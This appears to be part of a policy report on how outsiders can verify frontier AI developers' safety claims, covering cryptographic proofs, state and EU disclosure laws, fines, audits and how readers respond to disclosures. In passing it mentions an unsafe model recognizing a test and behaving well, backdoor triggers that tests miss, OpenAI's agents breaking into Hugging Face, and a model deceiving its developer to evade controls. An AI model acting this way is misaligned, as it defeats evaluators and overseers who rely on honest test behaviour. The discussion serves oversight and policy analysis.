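All three methods require the checker to have the genuine weights, so customers of a closed model can't use them. An outside evaluator working inside the company might have the weights and could check the replies customers receive with little effort, but the public would then again depend on the evaluator's honesty.

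| Method | Cost to the provider | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | 70 to 95 times the GPU time of processing the text, with FlashProve | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof |
| Secure hardware | About 3% to 15% of throughput in one set of measurements | The chip maker, and whoever controls the machine |
| Statistical test of replies | No more than ordinary use | The reference replies, and that the provider doesn't recognize the test |

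### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof establishes that a specific model produced a specific output from a specific input, which removes any doubt about whether the developer reported the result honestly. In the earlier example, a regulator who saw a 10% chance that a certifier passed every model ended at 86% after a pass. If she has the same doubt about a developer that tests its own model, she ends at 95% after a proven pass.

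That improvement depends on the quality of the test. A flawless proof doesn't help if an unsafe model recognized the test and behaved well, or if the tester's methods were too weak to bring out a dangerous skill. OpenAI could prove GPT-6.2 Sol's exact score on its self-improvement tasks without showing that anyone had tried hard to raise it.

A developer could also prove 20 results and publish only the best. A customer can use a model's fingerprint to be certain that it is the one that was tested, but the model may still have a planted trigger that the test missed.

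Proofs could still replace part of an auditor's work, and might help audits get closer to the freedom from deception that Brundage and colleagues want at AAL-4. With a proof, an auditor would no longer have to trust the developer about which model was tested, and could spend the time saved on questions that can only be answered through documents and interviews.

Regulators might want proof that a company serves only approved models, a use that ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* mentions. Random checks of replies to customers could support a rule requiring this, if regulators can demand a proof for any reply they choose. But these checks would not cover a model that no customer uses, so a company could prove that an approved model produced every reply it sold while using a more capable, untested model for internal research. To find out about that model, regulators would need inspectors inside the company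 or a law requiring the company to report it.

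## Legal duties to disclose, and penalties for false statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including models that no customer uses. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own. Someone reading a system card needs to know whether the law required the developer to disclose the information, who else saw the evidence, whether anyone independent had to check it, and what the penalty for a false statement would have been.

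| Law | Applies from | Who has the main duties | Independent check | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with annual revenue above $500 million | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | The same | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
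| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027, but January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits | The same | Annual audit | The same as New York |
| EU AI Act | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | Outside evaluators, under a voluntary code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Operations are the arithmetic steps used in training, including later fine-tuning, and revenue includes that of affiliates. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists two further thresholds for New York, $100 million in computing costs and harm to 100 people, but neither is in the amended act.

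### What a developer may still leave out

All three states require a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" on how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework covers the thresholds at which a capability becomes a concern, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside evaluators, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. When the developer releases a new or substantially changed model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how much outsiders were involved. These summaries can appear in a system card. Illinois also calls for them to be machine-readable, so that outsiders can check claims more easily.

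A large developer therefore can't lawfully release such a model and publish nothing about these risks, and a missing result looks worse if the developer promised the test in its framework. But each company writes its own framework, and none of the three laws requires a specific test. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which gives a regulator slightly more to enforce. A company that wants to stop testing for some danger can rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. It can also satisfy the duty to disclose outsiders' involvement by reporting that there was none.

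The duties concern only catastrophic risk, so these laws don't cover claims about ordinary reliability. All three states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without supervision, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

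Developers also have to report "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. An imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours. The definition is narrow and may not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. If the break-in injured nobody, OpenAI's duty to report it in California would depend on how a court applied the fourth definition. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in an analysis that late amendments to SB 53 had limited some kinds of incident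 to those that actually cause harm.

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) covers many more models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

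### Who receives the evidence

The public gets less information than the government does. Under California's law, developers send their internal-use summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In New York, they send them to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any other schedule. In Illinois, they send them to the state's emergency management agency. The states exempt these summaries and incident reports from their public records laws. An earlier draft of California's law would have made developers publish their risk assessments for internal models, but late amendments removed this requirement.

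Confidential filing should bring out some evidence that developers would never publish. But the California office receives only a summary, and SB 53 gives it no express right to demand the underlying assessment. If a developer tested an internal model with weak methods and summarized the result accurately, the office might have no way of knowing that the methods were weak.

In all three states, developers may also redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This improves on some of the voluntary agreements with evaluators, under which readers couldn't tell whether anything was missing. But "trade secrets" is a broad ground, and in California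 the developer first decides what qualifies, and nobody checks that decision unless the attorney general investigates.

The EU gives its regulator more information. Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model, redacted only where national security law requires it. The Act requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential. The Commission can also request further information, evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help, so it doesn't have to rely on the company's summary.

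### Who has to be checked, and by whom

A draft of SB 53 analyzed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped this requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state therefore has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

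Illinois filled this gap when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. From 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later, it has to hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. The details are in the engrossed text, a version printed before final passage, of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*:

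- Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result.
- The auditor gets unredacted copies of everything the developer published under the act, and any other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on site and take no notes.
- The report covers whether the developer has "substantially complied", any material deviations, the quality of its internal controls, and how the auditor reached its conclusions.
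- The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state.

A favorable report would establish only that the company followed its own framework, not that its models are safe, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily. The text mentions access to "materials" but does not expressly include interviews with staff or time with the model. It also relies on "generally accepted auditing standards", though very few exist in this field. The developer chooses its own auditor, as the Gujarati plants did under the old rules.

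The redactions could cause more trouble. If an auditor concluded that a developer had hidden too much, that finding would go in a report that the developer then redacts. The Illinois attorney general can ask for the report but is entitled only to the redacted version.

A New York State Senate bill, *S. 10373* (2026), introduced on May 15, would avoid this by requiring each large developer to hire a "third party verifier" every year. The verifier would assess whether the developer had followed its framework, where the framework was too unclear to judge, and whether each redaction was lawful. It would also compare its findings with what the company had told the public and the government about catastrophic risk. That comparison might have caught the difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts in August of how much AI had sped up its research, if the public one counted as a statement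 about catastrophic risk. The verifier would publish its own summary, and the state could inspect the full report. From 2029, developers could use only verifiers accredited by the state, which could revoke accreditation and stop a verifier's staff from going straight to work for a developer. If the bill doesn't pass before the legislature's two-year term ends at the close of 2026, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

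California has set rules for AI auditors without requiring developers to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 establishes how third-party organizations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The state will qualify and designate the organizations covered by SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. An earlier draft of SB 813 would have created a commission to write a minimum standard and a more demanding one, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

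Registering auditors could help customers rule out those with obvious conflicts of interest. It could also make a lenient auditor more persuasive, since customers may mistake the state's approval of the auditor for approval of the model. Careful developers are likely to volunteer for assessment first, which leaves the public with little evidence about the others.

On paper, the EU's Code requires more than California does. Signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. A developer is exempt if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. With so few evaluators available, the second exception could matter a lot. These evaluators test the model, whereas an Illinois auditor checks the company's compliance, so a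 developer that operates in both places may need both.

The weakest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that falsely tells customers it has an outside auditor could still be liable for deception under ordinary consumer law.

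### How a fine makes a statement more credible

The three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. These rules give readers more reason to believe a developer's statements when the fine is larger and the state is more likely to prove a falsehood.

Suppose a developer with an unsafe model would gain an amount G by claiming that the model is safe. The fine is F, and the state detects and proves the lie with probability q. If the developer cares only about money, it lies when

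G > q × F

Now suppose that G varies evenly between zero and $10 million across developers with unsafe models, and that every developer with a safe model makes the claim. The fine deters a share qF / $10 million of the unsafe group, so the likelihood ratio of the claim is

1 / (1 − qF / $10 million)

| Fine | Chance that the state proves the lie | Expected fine | Share of unsafe developers deterred | Belief that the model is safe, starting at 50% |
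|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | $0 | 0% | 50% |
| $1 million | 10% | $0.1 million | 1% | 50% |
| $1 million | 50% | $0.5 million | 5% | 51% |
| $3 million | 50% | $1.5 million | 15% | 54% |
| $15 million | 50% | $7.5 million | 75% | 80% |
| $15 million | 70% | $10.5 million | 100% | 100% |

A fine of $1 million would do little to deter a false claim that gains a company $10 million. For the smallest company with the main duties, that gain is about a week's revenue, and the fine is less than a day's. An audit that raised the chance of detection from 10% to 50% would barely change the deterrent, so readers would learn much more from the auditor's report than from the threat of a fine. The EU's maximum fine is larger for larger companies. At 3% of turnover, a company with $20 billion in sales could owe $600 million, and even a 2% chance of paying that would outweigh a gain of $10 million.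 But the AI Act's fines cover misleading information that a company supplies in response to the Commission's requests, so they make statements to the regulator more credible than statements to the public.

California and New York both cut their maximum penalties by 90 percent. California lowered its maximum from $10 million to $1 million shortly before passing SB 53. New York's original act, signed in December 2025, allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. An amendment in March 2026 cut these to $1 million and $3 million.

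The calculation leaves out some consequences of lying. The attorney general might treat several false statements as separate violations, and a company caught in one lie would lose credibility with customers and other regulators. The calculation also doesn't compare lying with publishing nothing. The maximum fine is the same for a false report as for failing to publish a required one, but everyone notices a missing report. If a false report has a 10% chance of being detected, its expected fine is a tenth of the fine for publishing nothing.

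Smaller developers face even less risk of a penalty. SB 53 forbids any developer of a frontier model from misleading people about catastrophic risk, but its fines apply only to those with revenue above $500 million. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap.

### Honest mistakes and chilled speech

None of the three states punishes a statement that a developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. OpenAI, for example, claims that GPT-6.2 Sol is below its High threshold. A developer that made such a claim while hiding a contrary result would struggle to show good faith. If its staff sincerely relied on a weak test, the developer would be protected as long as relying on that test was reasonable. The law therefore does more to discourage lying than to encourage careful testing, because there is no settled standard for elicitation and a court might find many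 weak tests reasonable.

Without the exemption, honest companies might stop discussing risk. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk. If a fifth of safe developers also stayed silent for fear of a wrongful penalty, the likelihood ratio in the table's row with a $15 million fine and a 50% chance of detection would fall from 4 to 3.2, and the reader's belief from 80% to 76%. The duty to publish reduces this problem for risk assessments, because silence is illegal too. It doesn't apply to interviews and blog posts, where lawyers worried about penalties can tell staff to say less.

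Employees are the most likely source of evidence that a statement was false. In California, developers may not punish staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The late amendments removed contractors from this protection, although contractors may run some of the tests. Illinois has similar protections. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the RAISE Act has none.

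The first prominent allegation under SB 53 depended on how a developer's framework was interpreted. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, because it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously over long periods. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The accusation isn't a finding that OpenAI broke the law, and better tests of the model wouldn't settle what the framework meant. S. 10373 would have a verifier point out such ambiguities every year, ideally before a release depended on them.

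### State laws and a federal standard

Supporters of the state laws argue that somebody has to act before a disaster, and that Congress hasn't. When Newsom signed SB 813, its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, said California was leading because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The Illinois law's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, presented it as a way to put safeguards in place before "a preventable catastrophe", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

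The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers. Levi and colleagues describe the three acts as part of an emerging patchwork that developers must comply with. Davis Wright Tremaine sees much less of a patchwork, because the three states use nearly the same definitions and thresholds, and thinks they have in effect created a national standard. The texts of the acts support that view for disclosure. Audits are the main exception, but a company that hires an auditor to comply with the Illinois act will produce a report that people in every other state can read.

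California and New York may let a developer meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois has a similar provision for its whole act, but it applies only if the federal rule requires equally strict audits. Congress could still preempt all three states' laws with a weaker federal one.

### Consumer and securities law

Laws against deception applied to AI developers before any of these acts, and they also cover claims unrelated to catastrophe. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive claims that matter to consumers, whether or not the company meant to deceive. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing on general-purpose text found 53%. Workado agreed to an order requiring it to keep evidence for such claims, and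 paid nothing. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but a company that later breaks its order risks a fine of more than $50,000 for each violation.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has punished similar claims to investors. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 to settle charges that they had made false statements about their use of AI. In both agencies' cases, investigators could compare a specific claim with a test result or with what the company did. They would find it much harder to disprove a vague claim such as "our safeguards are adequate."

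On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. An investigation doesn't mean the FTC has accused any of them of making a false statement, but it may uncover evidence because the agency can demand internal documents that readers of system cards don't see.

Selling shares to the public exposes a developer to much larger claims. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement, which contains the prospectus, misstated an important fact or left out a fact needed to keep the rest from being misleading. They don't have to prove the company intended to deceive them. If a developer sold $20 billion of shares and the price fell 10% when the truth came out, investors could claim up to about $2 billion, 2,000 times California's maximum fine.

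Even so, damages of that size might not deter a lie that raised the price by the same 10%, because the company would gain $2 billion for certain and repay it only if it lost in court. Much of the deterrence therefore comes from additional penalties, the personal liability of the directors and underwriters, and the possibility of prison for deliberate fraud.

Courts treat opinions and silence more leniently than false statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false merely because it proves wrong, but it can mislead if the company omits important facts about how it formed that opinion. A developer that wrote "we believe our models pose very low risk" might be liable if it hadn't done the testing that investors would assume. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Court held that pure silence doesn't violate the SEC's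 general rule against misleading statements, although half-truths do. Section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers registration statements, is stricter because it also creates liability for omitting information that the law requires.

Anthropic was preparing its first public sale of shares in November 2026, which would make its prospectus subject to Section 11. Investors could then sue over a safety claim that no state regulator would have the evidence or budget to pursue. But securities law protects people who buy shares, so it requires companies to disclose what matters to their value. A prospectus could leave out a danger that would mostly harm other people and cost the company little, without misleading any investor.

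## How regulators, customers and the public respond to disclosures

Disclosure laws work only if somebody reads what companies publish and draws sensible conclusions from it. Economic models of disclosure assume that readers think hard about what a company left out. In experiments, many people don't, and the people who hold the information seem to know that many won't.

### Silence in the laboratory

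Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the unraveling argument in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a game much like the earlier example of five safety grades. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or show nothing, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. With full unraveling, senders would have hidden only the 1s.

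Senders showed the favorable numbers and withheld the unfavorable ones. Jin and colleagues also asked both sides what they expected. Senders predicted receivers' guesses correctly on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions. Receivers also guessed in line with their stated beliefs rather than carelessly, but many believed the hidden numbers were higher than they were because they underestimated how often a withheld number was unfavorable.

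In laboratory games, many receivers remained too trusting unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of AI disclosures seldom get feedback, and get far less than players in those games, because a result that a developer hides usually stays hidden. They did get some in November 2026, when METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

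The theory can allow for trusting readers. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, every developer has evidence, and disclosure is free. A share n of readers take silence to mean average quality, 1/2. The others know that only developers below some threshold t are silent, and estimate t/2. If a developer cares about the average estimate, one at the threshold gets the same from disclosing as from silence:

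t = n × 1/2 + (1 − n) × t/2, which gives t = n / (1 + n)

| Share of trusting readers (n) | Quality below which developers stay silent (t) | Average quality of silent developers | Trusting readers' overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | None, as there are no such readers |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 25% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

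A small minority of trusting readers is enough to let the worst developers hide by staying silent. These readers are most mistaken when there are few of them, because only very bad developers stay silent then.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

One remedy is to make disclosure compulsory and easy to read. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced cards that showed customers a restaurant's hygiene grade. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in a 2003 study that a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its inspection score before the cards. Afterward, an A grade raised revenue by about 5%, and inspection scores rose by about 5%. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

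Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected more data and disputed the 20% figure. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California in the years before the cards. Illness fell sharply in 1998 across the region, including in counties that hadn't changed their grading. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to those counties and found the same apparent effect. They also objected that the original study had left out the most common foodborne germ after salmonella. A few outbreaks cause most of these hospital admissions, so a comparison over a few years can easily show a large change by chance.

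Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They found that illness in Los Angeles still fell relative to the rest of California, but the drop was large only in comparison with the center and north of the state. Compared with the rest of Southern California, it was statistically insignificant. Restaurants in neighboring counties might have cleaned up too, but the result would also fit the end of a regional outbreak.

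The dispute leaves it unclear whether the cards improved health, because Ho and colleagues found that better designs couldn't reliably detect even a substantial effect. The re-analysis focused on the illness figures, not on the separate evidence that customers responded to the cards. Higher inspection scores may mean that kitchens became cleaner, but there is some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time. Under an AI disclosure law, published scores could likewise rise without anyone being able to tell whether models had become safer. The law's effect on catastrophes would be even harder to measure, because they are much rarer than food poisoning.

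How prominently a grade is displayed also affects how people respond to it. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to show hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others. The researchers then added an alert only for low-scoring restaurants, using the same cutoff, and intentions fell by a further 9%. Restaurants that had received an alert were also less likely to get a second one. The alert was mostly a more prominent version of a score already on the site, so a result deep in a long system card may have much less influence than the same result on the page where a customer signs up.

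### Labels that raise trust

AI has no equivalent of the hygiene card yet, but researchers have tested how people might respond to one. In an early study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The labels increased people's trust and their willingness to use AI in both low-stakes and high-stakes situations, with a larger effect when the stakes were high. In the interviews, people said that a label could ease their worries about privacy and data protection, but would do less for worries about how well the system worked.

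Later evidence is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, cites a 2024 experiment in which AI certification labels had no effect. It also cites 2020 research that proposed a "trust tipping point", meaning that a label raises trust in a system people consider untrustworthy but adds nothing once the system seems trustworthy enough. That could explain why some experiments find an effect and others don't. It would also mean that labels most affect trust in the systems people doubt most, where a mistaken label could do the most damage.

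The subtitle of the robo-advisor study raises the question of whether formal verification might be irrelevant to trust "yet decisive for investment behavior". Stated trust and behavior can differ because people risk nothing by saying they trust a system, but they risk losing money when they hand over their savings. A company choosing a supplier also takes a risk, so opinion surveys may not predict its choice well.

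*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports that some people interviewed about AI labels distinguished between trusting AI in general and trusting a label about one model's performance. Twenty remarks expressed skepticism about AI in general, and eight expressed skepticism about regulation. A label for a single product may do little to change either kind of skepticism. One interviewee thought that users trust AI least and so would benefit most from a label. Others worried that technical measurements would overwhelm or bore users. Developers said they already trusted the systems they had built and relied on their own methods of explaining a model's output.

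Most of this research measures whether a label changes attitudes, but it can't measure whether the new attitudes are correct. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) compares how the two words affect the way people assign blame for a car's AI, their confidence in using it and their intention to use it. If either word raised confidence, it would do so without making the car safer.

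Suppose half of the AI products on sale are good enough for a certain job. Without a label, 40% of customers would use any given product, and a label raises that to 60%. A customer decides correctly if she uses a good product or avoids a bad one.

| Products that get the label | Customers who use a labeled product | Decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | No labeled products | 50% |
| All | 60% | 50% |
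| Only the good ones | 60% | 60% |
| Only the bad ones | 60% | 40% |

Researchers who showed people one labeled and one unlabeled product would find the same 20-point increase in use in each of the last three rows. They could tell the rows apart only by using real systems of known quality and counting how often people chose well.

The last row is plausible. Websites display seals certifying how they handle personal data, and *Formal verification for robo-advisors* cites studies in which such seals increased shoppers' trust. Benjamin Edelman found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) that sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe had checked its applicants only lightly, and untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. Shoppers who had learned to ignore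 the seal would have been better off than those who trusted it.

### Who changed their minds about Anthropic

Several readers who knew the subject well described in public how METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research had affected their views. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host, collected some of these reactions in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). The reactions are anecdotes from people who chose to speak, and nobody surveyed a wider group before and after the report.

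Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research changed his view the most. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong, and that the report makes him think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. His colleague Buck Shlegeris puts the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tried to check part of the finding with public data. He expected to cast doubt on it but said he ended up convinced.

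Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly, because he already believed that progress was accelerating. He was surprised that others were surprised, and pointed out that people inside the companies had been saying so for some time. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

Informed readers had reasons to doubt the company's claim. In an Anthropic system card, the median heavy user of the company's AI reported working twice as fast. Months before METR's assessment, a participant in *wunan's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, responded, "I basically just don't believe it," and cited METR's earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought Anthropic might be driving an acceleration but that it was too early to tell.

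METR therefore persuaded some readers of something they hadn't accepted from Anthropic, as the theory of certification would predict. But METR also had newer data, including scores for unreleased models that made the acceleration easier to see, so it's unclear from the reactions how much of the change came from METR's independence and how much from the data.

Rodriguez considers the philosopher Toby Ord's objection the strongest. Anthropic's training run for Mythos was much larger than those for its earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Ord thinks that, after allowing for that jump, the test scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Shlegeris replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, but were the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted.

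That reply may well be right, since METR says the hidden evidence made it take the finding more seriously, but outsiders can't check it. Because of the redactions, critics can address only the weaker part of METR's case, and METR's defenders can answer any criticism by pointing to evidence that neither side may discuss. Ord's objection should still make an outsider less sure of the figure, though not as much as it would if METR had only the test scores.

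Tadepalli's reaction is more useful to other readers than the rest because he did some of his own analysis. If five experts now believe in the acceleration but none of them looked at anything besides METR's report, their agreement adds little to what METR had already concluded. Greenblatt and Shlegeris also work for an organization that had recently tested OpenAI's monitoring alongside METR, so they may know METR's methods unusually well and be unusually inclined to trust them.

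Most members of the public learned about the report from the press, which passed on its caveats unevenly. Infobae reported that METR considered employees' 12-fold productivity estimates very weak evidence, while The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* listed the figure among its key takeaways and added that it was double what staff had reported a few months earlier. A summary at the top of KSL's article states that Anthropic "is accelerating AI development twice as fast as last year". METR had estimated that the models were improving twice as fast, not that their improvement was accelerating twice as fast.

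### Decisions that followed an evaluation

A change in someone's opinion matters less than a change in what a regulator permits or a customer buys. The Volkswagen scandal is a well-documented example of evidence changing what a regulator would permit. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published road tests in which the company's diesel cars polluted far more than they had in the laboratory. The company blamed technical problems. American regulators investigated, and in 2015 they made clear that they wouldn't certify its next diesel models until it explained the difference. The company admitted only then that its software detected tests. The regulators had a specific measurement that the company couldn't explain, and the power to keep its cars off the market.

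The published reactions to METR's report include no comparable decision by a regulator or a large customer. The clearest change of position came from Anthropic. Its policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said it hadn't reached that threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in its latest filing for its public sale of shares that it has now crossed the threshold, judging by the current pace and what it expects of its next models.

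The filing followed METR's report, but the report didn't necessarily cause it. On the day METR published, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic would soon report how it measured up to its own policy and announce new safety and security measures, according to ETV Bharat. The company's models had also improved since August, and lawyers preparing a share sale have their own reasons to correct an outdated statement. METR's report may have made the admission earlier or blunter, or Anthropic might have written the same thing without it.

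It is also hard to tell whether customers are responding to a disclosure. A bank that switches AI suppliers the month after a bad evaluation may be reacting to price. An internal memo citing the evaluation would be good evidence, but companies rarely publish such memos. Researchers could instead compare sales of products whose evaluations came out at different times, much as the hygiene studies compared counties. They would face the same problem that undermined the hygiene studies' comparison, because a new model or a widely reported hack can affect the whole market at once.

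### Warnings, advertising and lobbying

A developer's statement that its own technology is dangerous, such as Anthropic's admission, can be read in several ways. It can be a warning from people who know the most about the danger. It can be advertising, because a model powerful enough to be dangerous is presumably powerful enough to be useful. It can also be lobbying, if the company wants a rule that would burden its competitors more than itself.

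All three readings were possible in the autumn of 2026. On September 12, while METR was examining Anthropic's data, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a call for the industry to slow down. By the time METR reported, Anthropic was about to go public in what KSL said could be the largest first sale of shares ever. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed with it. The rivals may have supported it because they recognized the danger, or because a slowdown suits companies that are already ahead. Huang's objection is also hard to interpret, since Nvidia sells the chips that a faster race would need.

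OpenAI describes a similar development with pride, saying that it is "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher by March 2028. An investor could learn much the same thing from that sentence as from Anthropic's warning, so a reader can infer very little about a developer's motive from whether it sounds worried or proud.

What a developer does is better evidence:

| What a reader can look for | If it is mainly a warning | If it is mainly advertising | If it is mainly lobbying |
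|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's next step | It delays a release or pays for stronger safeguards | It sells the model on schedule | It campaigns for a particular rule |
| Who gets the details | Regulators, and people who can defend against the danger | Customers and investors | Lawmakers |
| Its response to reassuring new evidence | It withdraws the warning | It finds another impressive danger | It asks for the same rule on new grounds |

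Anthropic's August statement doesn't fit the advertising explanation well. A company that wanted to impress investors with its speed would have published its private estimate of just under 2, or rounded it up, but Anthropic wrote only that progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2. It also had a reason to word the statement cautiously, because crossing its own line would commit it to costly steps, which Rodriguez lists as making its AI much harder to steal and monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. When it later announced that it had crossed the line, it said only that it was evaluating the implications. If it now takes those steps, and the evaluators inside the company can confirm it, readers will have better evidence of its sincerity than any essay could provide.

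Take a reader who thinks it 30% likely that a danger is real. Suppose a developer would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real, and 60% of the time if it weren't, for the publicity. The warning alone should raise her estimate only to 39%. Now suppose the developer also holds back a profitable model for three months. A developer that has issued a warning would do this 60% of the time if the danger were real but only 10% of the time if it weren't. Seeing both the warning and the delay, she should put the chance at about 79%:

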